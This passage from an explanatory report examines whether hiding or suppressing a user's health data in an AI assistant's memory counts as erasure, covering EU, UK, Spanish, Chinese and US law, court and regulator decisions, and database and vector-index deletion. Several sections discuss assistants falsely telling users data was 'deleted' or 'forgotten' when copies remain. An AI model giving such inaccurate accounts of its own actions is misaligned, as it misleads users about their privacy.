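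Some users who type "forget that" only want the assistant to stop bringing it up. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) distinguishes several senses of forgetting in AI models, including "Knowing X but choosing not to act on it". Suppression is the correct response for these users.

Article 18 gives a right to restriction in four cases: the person disputes the data's accuracy, the processing is unlawful and the person prefers restriction to erasure, the person needs the data for a legal claim, or the controller is still considering an objection. Ana's wish not to hear about epilepsy isn't one of them. Ana could instead withdraw her consent to one use of the diagnosis, or object to that use under Article 21 if the company relies on its own legitimate interests.

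If she withdraws consent to any use of the diagnosis, an instruction not to mention it is not enough. If she only wants the assistant not to mention it, that is an ordinary preference, and an instruction may be enough. The assistant can usually find out which she means by asking, "Should I delete it, or keep it and stop bringing it up?" Until she answers, the company can hide the note.

### Laws outside the GDPR, and Spain's addition to it

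California comes closest to defining deletion. Under section 7022 of the regulations that implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business complies with a deletion request by permanently and completely erasing the information from its existing systems, deidentifying it, or aggregating it with other people's. The section doesn't list hiding the information as a way to comply. The right covers information that the business collected from the consumer, which more clearly describes what Ana typed than what the system inferred. A business that receives a request through the wrong channel must either treat it as properly submitted or tell the person how to submit it.

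Under the California rule, a business may delay deleting data in an archive or backup until it restores that system to active use, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. A business could therefore keep Ana's diagnosis in an unused backup for a long time without breaking this rule.

Virginia goes further and accepts a form of suppression, though only for data that a company obtained from a source other than the consumer. The company can delete the data, keeping only a record of the request and the minimum needed to make sure the rest stays deleted. Or it can opt the person out of all processing except for purposes that the statute exempts. Under the second option, the company keeps the data but has still legally fulfilled the request. Connecticut and Texas have similar rules. Legislators had in mind companies such as data brokers, which would otherwise delete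 a record and buy it again the following month.

Ana told the assistant about her epilepsy herself, so a company can't use this route for the note. The neurologist's appointment is less clear. The assistant read it in her calendar, where the clinic may have put it, but Ana connected the calendar. A company could argue that the clinic was the source, and Ana could answer that she supplied the data by giving the assistant access.

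The United Kingdom kept the right to erasure in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already taken a softer position on data that an organisation can't yet delete. In 2014 guidance, it accepted that such data could be "beyond use" if the organisation would not use it to make decisions about the person or affect them in any way, gave no other organisation access, protected it properly and committed to deleting it permanently once possible. The regulator now applies the phrase to backups that will be overwritten on a fixed schedule. A note in a live memory store doesn't qualify, because the company can delete it now.

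Spain requires something that looks like suppression. Spanish law calls erasure *supresión*, which can mislead a reader comparing the two terms. Under Article 32 of Organic Law 3/2018, a controller that erases data must first block them. It must set the data aside and prevent all processing, including viewing, except to make them available to courts, prosecutors and competent authorities investigating liability for the processing. When the limitation periods for that liability run out, the controller must destroy the data. So a Spanish company might lawfully store Ana's diagnosis for years after her request, but only where neither the assistant nor ordinary staff could read it.

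China's Personal Information Protection Law makes the broadest allowance. Article 47 requires a company to delete personal information in several cases, such as when the person withdraws consent. If a legal retention period hasn't expired, or if deletion is technically difficult, the company must instead stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. "Technically difficult" could plausibly cover a fact in a model's weights, but hardly a note with its own row in a database. GB/T 35273, a Chinese national standard on personal information, also defines deletion rather weakly, as removing information from everyday business systems so that nobody can search for or access it. A copy in an offline archive might meet that definition. A soft-deleted note in the assistant's live database probably wouldn't, because it is still in an everyday system.

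When these laws let a company keep data it would otherwise have to delete, they generally require the company to stop using the data for ordinary purposes. Instructing an assistant to suppress a fact does not meet this condition under any of these laws.

### Legal claims and court orders

A valid erasure request doesn't always require the company to delete everything. If Ana were suing the company because its assistant had recommended a dangerous route, both sides might need the April chat as evidence, and Article 17 would allow the company to keep it for that purpose. The company should then move the chat to where the assistant can't access it. The EDPB recommends restricting data kept in this way or storing them separately, and found that some controllers fail to do so.

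A lawsuit between other parties can have the same effect. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those it would delete at a user's request or to comply with privacy law. The publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be deleting the evidence. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

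If Ana had used ChatGPT and deleted her chats on 1 June 2025, they would have disappeared from her account but been stored for the lawsuit. OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

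The GDPR doesn't clearly allow a company to keep data because of an American order like this. The exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, so a New York judge can't create one. The exception for legal claims isn't limited in this way, but it covers only what is necessary, and it's debatable whether a copyright case makes it necessary to keep one woman's conversation about epilepsy. A company subject to both the order and the GDPR could at least tell her that a copy exists, why, and who can open it.

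### Proof that she asked

The GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply, and the EDPB considers it good practice to use software that automatically records each deletion. California requires businesses to keep records of consumer requests for at least 24 months. The company will therefore keep some record relating to 1 June.

The company's proof of deletion doesn't have to include the diagnosis. A record could consist of an account number, the date of the request, the words "one health memory and two chats", the date of deletion and the name of the process that carried it out. Using Ana's original message as proof would preserve the diagnosis, because she named her epilepsy in it. If she wants every mention gone, the company should write the neutral record and then delete her message.

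### Keeping something so that the rest stays deleted

*Proximus* also shows how a suppressed fact can come back. The subscriber made his request on 13 January 2019, and Proximus marked his details as confidential. On 31 January his telephone operator, Telenet, sent a routine update containing new details for him without the mark. Proximus's system processed the update automatically and put him back in the directories. He noticed in August. The CJEU held that a provider in this position must pass on the withdrawal of consent to the operator that supplies the data and to the other directory providers that received them.

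Full deletion can't prevent this by itself. If Proximus had deleted every trace of the subscriber, it couldn't have recognised him when the next update arrived. Organisations therefore keep suppression lists, which are minimal records that let them recognise deleted data and avoid collecting them again. The UK regulator advises organisations to keep such lists of people who have refused marketing, with just enough information to respect their wishes. Spain's law expressly allows a company to keep the identifying details it needs to avoid sending future marketing to someone who has objected. California lets a business keep a record of a deletion request to ensure that the data stay deleted.

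A marketing suppression list works because the email address on it is usually harmless. The person doesn't mind the company knowing the address as long as it sends nothing there. Ana's case is different, because a list that stops the assistant from saving the fact that she has epilepsy again has to contain some form of that secret.

Technical disguises are of limited help. The company could store a hash, a short code computed from a text that nobody can directly turn back into the text. But anyone with a list of diseases can hash each name and look for a match, and the hash of "epilepsy" won't catch "seizures". An embedding would catch both, but it is a derived copy of the diagnosis. A block on all health topics gives away much less, but it also blocks health facts that Ana wants the assistant to remember.

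Under the recitals, controllers should not keep personal data solely so that they can respond to potential requests. That passage concerns checking the identity of people who ask for access, so it doesn't forbid suppression lists, but it is a reason not to keep a sensitive entry as a precaution. Under the GDPR, an entry saying that Ana wants no memory of epilepsy would itself be health data and would need its own justification. Her consent would be the simplest. The company can explain what a lasting block would require it to keep and ask whether she wants one. If she declines, it can delete everything and accept that the assistant may learn of the condition if she mentions it again. If she accepts, only the software that writes memories should be able to read the entry, and the entry should never be included in the model's prompt.

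The company can often avoid the problem by cutting off the assistant's access to the sources of the fact. If it deletes the chats along with the note and stops reading the calendar, it needs no list until Ana brings up the diagnosis herself.

### Ana's request under each law

The table covers the case where Ana wanted deletion, the law in question applies to the company, and the company has so far only hidden the note "User has epilepsy" in its live memory store.

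| Law | Is hiding the note enough? | What may stay | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | No, except while the company assesses the request | Data needed under an exception, such as legal claims, and a neutral record of the request | Erasure without undue delay, reply within one month, extendable by two |
| Spain: GDPR and Organic Law 3/2018 | Only as blocking, out of reach of the assistant and ordinary staff | The blocked data, until liability for the processing expires | As under the GDPR, then destruction |
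| United Kingdom: UK GDPR | No, because the company can delete a live note | Backup copies that are beyond use until overwritten | Erasure without undue delay, reply within one month, extendable by two |
| California | No | Backup copies until restored or used, and a record of the request | 45 days, extendable to 90 |
| Virginia, for what Ana typed | No | Data that the statute exempts | 45 days, extendable to 90 |
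| Virginia, for data from another source | Yes, if the company opts her out of all processing that isn't exempt | The data themselves | 45 days, extendable to 90 |
| China: Article 47 | No, unless a retention period applies or deletion is technically difficult | In those two cases, a stored and secured copy | None stated in the article |

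## How regulators and courts have judged data that was hidden instead of erased

Regulators and courts have seldom had to decide whether hiding data counts as erasing them. Most disputes about erasure concern whether an organisation had to delete something, so they don't address what deletion involves. The clearest European rulings come from Austria, where the Supreme Court ordered a company to delete archived data that banks had once been able to look up but could no longer see. In the United States, the main cases concern companies that told users their data had been deleted when they hadn't.

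### What European regulators found in 2025

The EDPB's report on erasure, adopted on 10 February 2026, has the widest coverage, but its sample is a poor match for Ana's company. According to the EDPB, the authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and 764 answered. Of those, 431 were in the public sector, about half of them local authorities, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years. The report's recommendations aren't binding, and it contains no ruling on records that software merely hides from searches. The closest the EDPB comes to that issue is criticizing companies that close an account and keep the data.

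Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers excluded backups from every erasure request without giving a reason. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always wise, because an organisation may need an intact copy after an attack. If the organisation leaves a backup unedited, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Suppose Ana's company deletes her note on 1 June, then restores its database in August from a copy made in late May. The note comes back unless the company has kept a list of deletions and applies it again.

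The report does not settle how long the backup copy may stay. Some controllers wait until a new backup overwrites the old one, which can take a month or much longer. One authority found it difficult to say whether deletion in stages over long periods still happens "without undue delay", and the EDPB says it may issue guidance on what those words mean for backups.

The EDPB also describes a controller that hides data before erasing it. When a retention period ends, the controller's software extracts everything about a person from all its systems, moves the data to a separate system that employees can't open, and erases it a month later. The EDPB calls this an interesting solution. Ordinary soft deletion sets no date for erasure, so a database that marks Ana's note as deleted may hide it without ever erasing it.

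Organisations commonly anonymise data instead of deleting it, often because they want to keep figures for statistics. Several authorities found that controllers were unsure what counts as anonymous. Some mid-sized organisations used strong methods, while some large ones used weak masking. If Ana's company replaced her name on the note with an account number, it could still look up the number, so the note would still be personal data. To anonymise the note, the company would have to remove every link to her account, and then the assistant couldn't use it to personalise anything.

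The EDPB published the national authorities' own reports as an annex, *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026). In the Bulgarian report, 20 of 23 controllers said they used no technical means to process erasure requests. The Bulgarian authority praised one of the few that did, a platform that deletes a user's profile immediately. It also found that controllers generally act on requests that arrive through the wrong channel, which is mildly encouraging for users who make their erasure requests in a chat.

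### Why so few cases end in a ruling

Regulators enforce the right to erasure. When the EDPB wrote its report, its register held more than 500 final decisions on erasure from cross-border cases, more than on any other topic. Fines can in theory reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The fines in the report are much smaller. Finland's authority fined a parking enforcement company 75,000 euros, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to 70,000. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company 6,000 euros for ignoring requests. Malta's authority imposed no fine but ordered a car insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation and never bought a policy. All three organisations had kept the data, and none had hidden a record and argued that this was enough.

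Such arguments rarely lead to a decision, partly because a company can give way first. Authorities may close a complaint without any corrective measure if the company complies during the investigation. Ireland's authority, which supervises many large technology companies, settles most of its erasure complaints amicably. If Ana complained about a hidden note, the company could delete it. That would give her what she wanted, but later users would have no published decision on whether hiding the note had been lawful.

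### The archive that a data centre could still read

In the Austrian case, a company had put a man on a warning list that banks share about people in payment difficulties. He paid in full in August 2005, and the company had the list updated to say so. On 9 April 2008 he objected to the entry and demanded its deletion, but the company refused. The system automatically "deleted" the entry on 18 September 2008, when a three-year period had run out.

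After that, banks could no longer see the entry. It went into an archive so that someone could later trace what companies had reported and when. The firm that served as the list operator's data centre could still open the archive.

The trial court dismissed the man's claim on the ground that his data had been deleted in September 2008. The appeal court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the danger to him came from outsiders reading the list and that blocking their access removed this danger without destroying the data. Defenders of suppression make the same argument when they say that what matters is its effect.

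In *6Ob112/10d* (2010), Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH), held that restricting access to data doesn't satisfy a person's demand for deletion. The data were still accessible in full to a smaller circle. Such a restriction might mean that a database no longer counts as public, but once a person has demanded deletion, the controller must delete the data physically. The data centre belonged to a separate company, but this made no difference because that company worked for the list's operator. The court gave the defendant 14 days to delete the data and inform the man's lawyer.

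The judges relied on their own decision of 15 April 2010 (6 Ob 41/10p), in which they held that a controller can't meet a deletion request by restricting access afterwards.

Ana's case is very similar. She asked for deletion, and the company marked her note so that retrieval skips it. The assistant can no longer read the note, just as the banks could no longer read the entry. But an administrator or any contractor who runs the database still can. By the Austrian court's reasoning, the company hasn't deleted the note. Instruction-based suppression would be even further from deletion, because the model would still receive the diagnosis.

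### The block list that survived

A December 2009 decision by the same court, the OGH's *6Ob41/09m*, seems to point the other way, because it let a credit bureau keep data that the bureau had only blocked. Some time before 2003, the bureau had put a businessman on a block list at his insistence. Customers could then no longer look him up online. They had to give a sufficient reason to the head of one department, the only employee who could answer them. From September 2003 he repeatedly demanded that the bureau delete his data. Two lower courts ordered it to delete at least some of the data, but the Supreme Court reversed their rulings.

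The court did not treat the block as a form of deletion. Austrian law at the time let people demand deletion without giving a reason, but only from a "publicly accessible" file. The court had found credit databases publicly accessible in earlier cases, where customers effectively decided for themselves whether they had good grounds to look someone up. It distinguished this case because the bureau made that decision each time.

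The two cases also differ in the order of events, which the Supreme Court stressed in 2010. The bureau had blocked the businessman's data before he formally demanded deletion, whereas the man on the warning list demanded deletion before his data was hidden. A company can't use the earlier ruling against Ana, because her right under the GDPR doesn't depend on whether the public can read the assistant's memory.

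The block list also let enquirers know that something was being withheld, a flaw that an assistant can easily reproduce. In 2007 an extract from the bureau's database noted that the firm wanted the bureau to give out no information about it, and added that this didn't directly imply worse credit. Austria's data protection commission had already recommended, in November 2005, that the bureau stop telling enquirers about the man's wish. Such a notice will make readers suspect that something is wrong. An assistant that answers "You asked me not to bring up your epilepsy" while Ana's colleagues are looking at her screen does more harm, because it reveals the secret itself.

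These rulings don't bind anyone interpreting Article 17 of the GDPR today. They applied Austria's Data Protection Act of 2000, and the Constitutional Court (VfGH) annulled the provision behind them with effect from the end of 2016. The GDPR has applied since 2018. But the annulled provision only set out when a person could demand deletion without giving a reason. It didn't define deletion, and the rulings' explanation of why a readable archive isn't enough makes just as much sense under the GDPR.

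### The customer who became somebody else

In December 2018 Austria's data protection authority accepted an insurer's response to a deletion request, although the insurer hadn't physically deleted all the data. Someone had entered personal data in an online insurance application and later asked the insurer to delete it. The insurer deleted some of the data and overwrote the name and address with those of an invented customer. The applicant complained that this wasn't erasure.

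The authority dismissed the complaint. LHR's *GDPR*, a law firm's commentary, reports the authority's view that removing the data's connection to a person can in principle be a means of erasure under Article 4(2), which lists erasure and destruction as separate operations. DORDA's *Austria*, another firm's summary, says the authority accepted consistent anonymisation in place of physical and technical deletion. The authority required that neither the insurer nor anyone else be able to restore the connection without disproportionate effort, but it didn't require restoration to be permanently impossible.

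This decision is more lenient than the Supreme Court's about the method of erasure, but under both, a record that can still be read has not been erased. The archive still held the man's details under his own name, whereas the insurer's database no longer contained the applicant's name or address. A note that says "User has epilepsy" does not count as deleted under either decision if it stays attached to Ana's account and is hidden only by a mark that anyone with the right access can remove.

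The company could try to follow the insurer's example in two ways. It could overwrite the word "epilepsy" in the note, which would amount to deleting the fact. Or it could keep the sentence and detach it from her account. That might work for a short note, but rarely for the chat of 2 March, because people mention their town, job and relatives in conversation, and those details can identify them even without a name.

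### Notes in the margin and deactivated accounts

The question has also come up with paper records. In December 2023, Belgium's data protection authority ordered the diocese of Ghent to comply with a person's request to be erased from the baptism register. The diocese had been willing only to add a margin note saying that the person had left the Church, which is much like flagging a database row instead of deleting it. The diocese challenged the order in court, and the case reached the CJEU. The EDPB listed it among the pending referrals in its 2026 report.

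Ireland's authority had reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2023, when it allowed the archdiocese of Dublin to keep its baptism entries. The archdiocese said it needed a complete register to avoid baptising anyone twice. The disagreement is about whether a church has a good enough reason to keep the entry, and a marginal note matters only if the church has such a reason. Ana's company has no comparable reason to keep a memory note that it has promised never to use.

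Ashley Madison, a dating website for people looking for affairs, let users hide or delete their profiles. Deactivating an account was free and removed the profile from other users' searches, but the company kept the data indefinitely in case the person returned. Users could instead pay $19 for a "Full Delete". In 2015, hackers stole the site's user data and published it.

After a joint investigation, the privacy commissioners of Canada and Australia reported in 2016 that the company had no justification for keeping deactivated accounts indefinitely, since nearly all users who came back did so within about a month. The case supports hiding data for a short period, in which a person can change their mind, and then deleting it. The theft also shows a weakness in the argument from effects, because hiding a record protects a person only from people who use the system as intended. Someone who copies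 the whole database gets the hidden rows too.

### When calling it deletion is deceptive

American federal law gives Ana no general right to have her data erased, but it does prohibit deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces it, defined deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does. The company needn't have intended to mislead anyone.

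Under this test, a company may be free to keep the data and still break the law by saying that it deleted them.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. According to the FTC's complaint of January 2021, the company led users to believe that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts, but until at least October 2019 it kept them all indefinitely. The FTC didn't need to show that anyone had looked at the photos. Under the settlement, which became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC also took the unusually far-reaching step of making it delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

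The case against Amazon in May 2023 is closer to Ana's, because it concerned an assistant. Amazon told users of Alexa, its voice assistant, that they could delete their voice recordings. The FTC and the Department of Justice alleged that for a long time, when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it removed the audio but kept written transcripts. They also alleged that it kept location data in some databases after users asked it to delete that data. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled for $25 million. The settlement bars it from building or improving its products with data that users have asked it to delete.

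The penalty can't be attributed to the false promise alone, because the government also accused Amazon of violating a separate law on children's privacy. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the facts in either case. The complaints show what the FTC considers deceptive, but a judge might disagree if a company contested one.

Ashley Madison's operators settled similar charges in December 2016. The FTC alleged that they had kept users' data for up to a year after those users paid for the site's "Full Delete" service.

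The test raises two difficulties when applied to Ana's assistant. One is what "forget" means to a reasonable user. A company could argue that everyone understands it loosely, as a promise not to bring the subject up again. That might be right for a nickname or an old hobby, but it's much less convincing for a diagnosis, and it fails if the reply says "deleted" or "removed from my memory". The company could also point to a help page that explains the limits of the control. But the FTC's policy statement warns that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression, and few people open a help page after an assistant has told them the matter is settled.

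The other difficulty is deciding who made the statement, since a model generates "I've forgotten that" without an employee approving it. A Canadian tribunal considered a similar question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the customer damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision is a small claims ruling about a refund and binds no American court, but a company that lets a model confirm deletions should expect to be held responsible for those confirmations.

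In Europe, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits misleading statements to consumers, and the GDPR requires controllers to process data fairly and transparently. Even when Spanish law lets a company keep a blocked copy for years, the company may not tell the user that no copy exists.

A company can avoid most of this risk by wording its messages accurately. "I won't bring this up again, but it's still in your saved memories" would satisfy many users, and the rest would know to look for the delete button.

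### Blocking what a model says about people

The complaints against OpenAI concern facts or errors about people that ChatGPT produces from its training. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would also block everything else about the person.

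noyb's second complaint, which it filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, and it mixed this invention with correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT the ability to search the web, and it stopped repeating the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that a company can't comply with the GDPR by hiding false data from users while it continues to process them internally.

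Whether that objection succeeds depends partly on whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs. If so, there may be nothing in the model to erase, and blocking an answer could be the most the law requires. The EDPB was more cautious in December 2024, saying that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must examine each model. Ana's company can't use the Hamburg argument for her note, because the note is an ordinary record that anyone with access to the store can read.

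The first complaint moved from Austria to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025. Neither complaint appears among the enforcement actions that the EDPB describes in its 2026 report, though that list isn't complete.

OpenAI offers a form titled "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". According to the company's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can use the form to ask that ChatGPT stop showing information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Applicants must name the information, link to chats in which it appears, give detailed reasons and prove their identity. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against interests such as freedom of expression. It considers factors including the information's age and sensitivity, whether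 the person has a public role, and whether the person was a child at the time.

These criteria resemble those for search-engine delisting, and the result is similar too. A successful request prevents the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't remove the information from other websites, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it deletes anything from its own systems. The company notes that people sometimes call such a request "erasure", but the form's title is more exact because it refers only to removal from responses.

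This form would be wrong for Ana because it covers information that ChatGPT learned from the public internet or finds there, while her diagnosis comes from her own chats. She would have to send an identity document and links to the chats that mention her epilepsy, then argue that her privacy outweighs the public interest, although there is no public interest in her diagnosis. At best, the assistant would stop mentioning the diagnosis, but the note could remain stored. She should instead use the memory controls and ask for her account data to be deleted.

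### What decided the cases

The table sets out the decisions in which an organisation hid data, disguised them or removed only some of the copies.

| Case | What the organisation did | What remained | What decided the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau, Austria, 2009 | Blocked online searches before the formal demand | Full record, available through one manager | The bureau controlled each disclosure | No duty to delete under the provision he relied on |
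| Warning list, Austria, 2010 | Archived the entry after the demand | Full record, readable by a data centre | Somebody could still read it | Order to delete within 14 days |
| Online insurance, Austria, 2018 | Overwrote name and address | Data without a connection to the person | Nobody could restore the connection with reasonable effort | Complaint dismissed |
| Ashley Madison, Canada and Australia, 2016 | Hid deactivated profiles | Full record, kept so that users could return | Indefinite storage had no justification | Finding against the company |
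| Everalbum, United States, 2021 | Deactivated accounts | All photos and videos | Users believed that the company had deleted them | Settlement, with deletion of photos and models |
| Alexa, United States, 2023 | Deleted audio recordings | Transcripts, and some location data | Copies survived a promise to delete | Settlement for 25 million dollars |

In the Austrian cases, the Supreme Court gave most weight to whether anyone could still read the data. If even a handful of technicians could, the data had not been erased. A company would find it hard to show that nobody can read a soft-deleted note, because somebody has to maintain the database.

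The insurer won because it had given up its own ability to find out who the applicant was. Ashley Madison, by contrast, kept deactivated profiles so that it could restore them. A company that hides Ana's note in case she changes her mind is in Ashley Madison's position, and it can defend keeping the note for a few weeks more easily than for a few years.

Amazon's claim of deletion failed because copies of the data survived, even though it had deleted the recordings. Similarly, if a company deletes the note "User has epilepsy" but the diagnosis remains in a summary, it is still false to say that the assistant has deleted all its information about the user's health.

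The United States was the only place where what a company told users could decide a case on its own, because the FTC acted on the broken promise. It is also the only factor a company can fix quickly, by changing the text on a button.

None of these decisions concerns the memory of an AI assistant. The Alexa case is the closest, but it dealt with recordings and transcripts, and no regulator had to consider a system that keeps a fact and instructs a model not to mention it. Ana would be asking a regulator to extend the Austrian reasoning to a new kind of record. This would be a small extension for a note in a database, but a larger one for summaries, embeddings and other material the system made from the note, because neither Austrian case required a decision on how far deletion extends beyond the original entry.

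## Deleting the record from databases, indexes, logs and backups

Ana's note, "User has epilepsy", may be a single row in a database table, which an engineer can delete with one short command. The text can still remain on the company's disks for weeks or months, because databases delay erasing deleted data and other systems keep their own copies.

### A flag and a filtered query

Suppose the assistant keeps its notes in a table called `memories`, and Ana's note is row 17. A soft delete leaves the row in place and fills in a column that was empty before:

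```sql
UPDATE memories SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 17;
```

To look up what it remembers about Ana, the assistant then runs a query that skips rows with a deletion date:

```sql
SELECT text FROM memories
WHERE user_id = 'ana' AND deleted_at IS NULL;
```

Anyone who runs this query without its last condition can still retrieve the diagnosis. So can any program, such as an export tool, whose developer forgot the condition. A filter is still more reliable than an instruction to a model, because a database applies it the same way every time.

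Engineers have good reasons to do this. The column makes a mistaken deletion reversible and records when the deletion happened, which helps an engineer investigating a complaint. Keeping the row also preserves any references to it that other tables may contain. If a table of trips records that the assistant used note 17 for the April plan, deleting the note would leave that record referring to a note that no longer exists. Many databases prevent this with a foreign key constraint, a rule that blocks the deletion of a row while another row refers to it.

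Regulators haven't accepted such constraints as an excuse. Sun and colleagues describe how the French retailer Carrefour couldn't delete email addresses, and the Danish company Taxa couldn't delete phone numbers, because their databases used these details to link tables. The regulators ordered both companies to redesign their systems. The French authority also fined the online retailer Brico Privé 500,000 euros in a case where the company had responded to erasure requests by deactivating accounts but keeping the data.

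Ana's company could satisfy both its engineers and the regulator by keeping row 17 and emptying its text. This would preserve the references and the deletion date without keeping the diagnosis in the row. But emptying a field doesn't immediately remove the old text from the disk either.

### What a delete command leaves behind

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, doesn't overwrite a row when a program changes or deletes it. A query that started earlier may still need the old version, so PostgreSQL marks that version as dead and leaves it in the file. After a real `DELETE`, no ordinary query can return Ana's note, but someone who reads the file directly can still find it.

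A maintenance command called `VACUUM` later frees the space for new rows, but the old bytes can remain until new data overwrite them. `VACUUM FULL` copies the live rows into a new file and discards the old one. The operating system then treats the old file's space as free, but the drive can still hold the old content there for a while.

Cassandra and other log-structured databases don't change a data file after writing it. To delete a note, they write a marker called a tombstone to a newer file. Queries that find the tombstone skip the note, but its text stays in the older file until compaction, which merges files and drops deleted entries. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier research showing that data deleted this way can stay on disk for a long time. Researchers have built Lethe, a database that lets users control how long deletion takes, so long delays aren't an unavoidable part of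 the design.

Speed is the usual argument for delaying deletion, but it is a weak one for an assistant, which probably reads its memories far more often than it deletes them. In experiments that Sun and colleagues cite, immediate deletion slowed two databases, Redis and PostgreSQL, by up to 20 per cent. But when Chakraborty and colleagues tested PostgreSQL with a mix of one-fifth deletions and four-fifths reads, deleting and vacuuming took less time overall than deleting alone, because clearing out dead rows made the other operations faster. Vacuuming added time only when the workload consisted entirely of deletions.

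### Where suppression falls on the scale of erasure

Chakraborty and colleagues' four grades of erasure differ in what can still go wrong afterwards. Their model attaches policies to each piece of data $X$. A policy states who may use the data, for what purpose and between which dates, and $P(t)$ is the set of policies in force at time $t$. If Ana withdraws all permission to use the diagnosis on 1 June, $P(t)$ is empty from then on. Three things can then go wrong:

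- **Illegal read:** someone or something reads $X$ at a time $t$ when $P(t) = \varnothing$.
- **Illegal inference:** $X = f(Y)$, meaning that someone can reconstruct the erased data from other data $Y$ that remain.
- **Inversion:** someone can reverse the operation that made the data unreadable.

The table gives their assessment of each grade and the PostgreSQL action they match to it. The first row applies the same tests to instruction-based suppression, which isn't among their grades.

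| Grade | Illegal read | Illegal inference | Inversion | PostgreSQL action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based suppression | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |
| Reversibly inaccessible | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Add a column, such as `deleted_at` |
| Deleted | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out | `DELETE` and `VACUUM` |
| Strongly deleted | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | `DELETE` and `VACUUM FULL` |
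| Permanently deleted | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not supported |

Instruction-based suppression falls below the lowest grade of deletion. Every time the assistant's software copies the note into a prompt, it reads data that no policy allows it to read. A soft delete at least prevents that.

Two of the assessments look generous. Soft deletion prevents illegal reads only in queries that include the filter, since the company can still open the row without it. `VACUUM FULL` cleans up one table but doesn't remove derived copies such as the April plan or a memory summary, so the company has to find and delete those itself before it can claim strong deletion. PostgreSQL doesn't support permanent deletion because no database command can sanitise the drive.

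### Vectors that stay in the index

An assistant that searches its memory by meaning also needs an index of embeddings, often called vectors. The most common type, HNSW, links each vector to its nearest neighbours, and a search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the closest match. Removing a vector can break paths that other searches need, so many systems only mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results.

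*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested what remains after deletion by storing 5,000 Wikipedia passages in each of three systems and deleting 500. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted passages, but its files were as large as before, and the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the index almost unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS has no delete function, so an app built on it can only hide results. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, but inferred that the vectors survived because its storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This is weaker evidence, because writing new data could have increased the storage whether or not the old vectors remained.

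The researchers then tried to turn vectors back into text with Vec2Text, a model that guesses a text, computes its embedding and revises the guess to bring that embedding closer to the original vector. For 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered the diagnosis in 28.0 per cent and the surname in 49.9 per cent. To check that these weren't lucky guesses, they ran the model on 200 random vectors. It produced many names, but none belonged to a patient in the comparison data.

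Real medical notes were much harder to recover. For 100 intensive-care records, the overlap between the recovered and original text was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on medical text raised it to 0.077, and a more thorough search raised it to 0.232 on the notes the researchers retained.

Chakraborttii and colleagues also argue that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They used other models to measure the similarity between texts they had already recovered and the originals. They didn't recover the texts from those models' vectors. When they tried the attack on OpenAI embeddings, the overlap was only 0.020.

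Ana's note is easier to recover than a hospital record because it is short and predictable. An intruder who knows the embedding model could try a list of illnesses and look for a match, as with a hash. The original sentence may also remain next to the vector, because ChromaDB keeps record details in SQLite, a small database whose standard delete command leaves old content in the file until something overwrites it.

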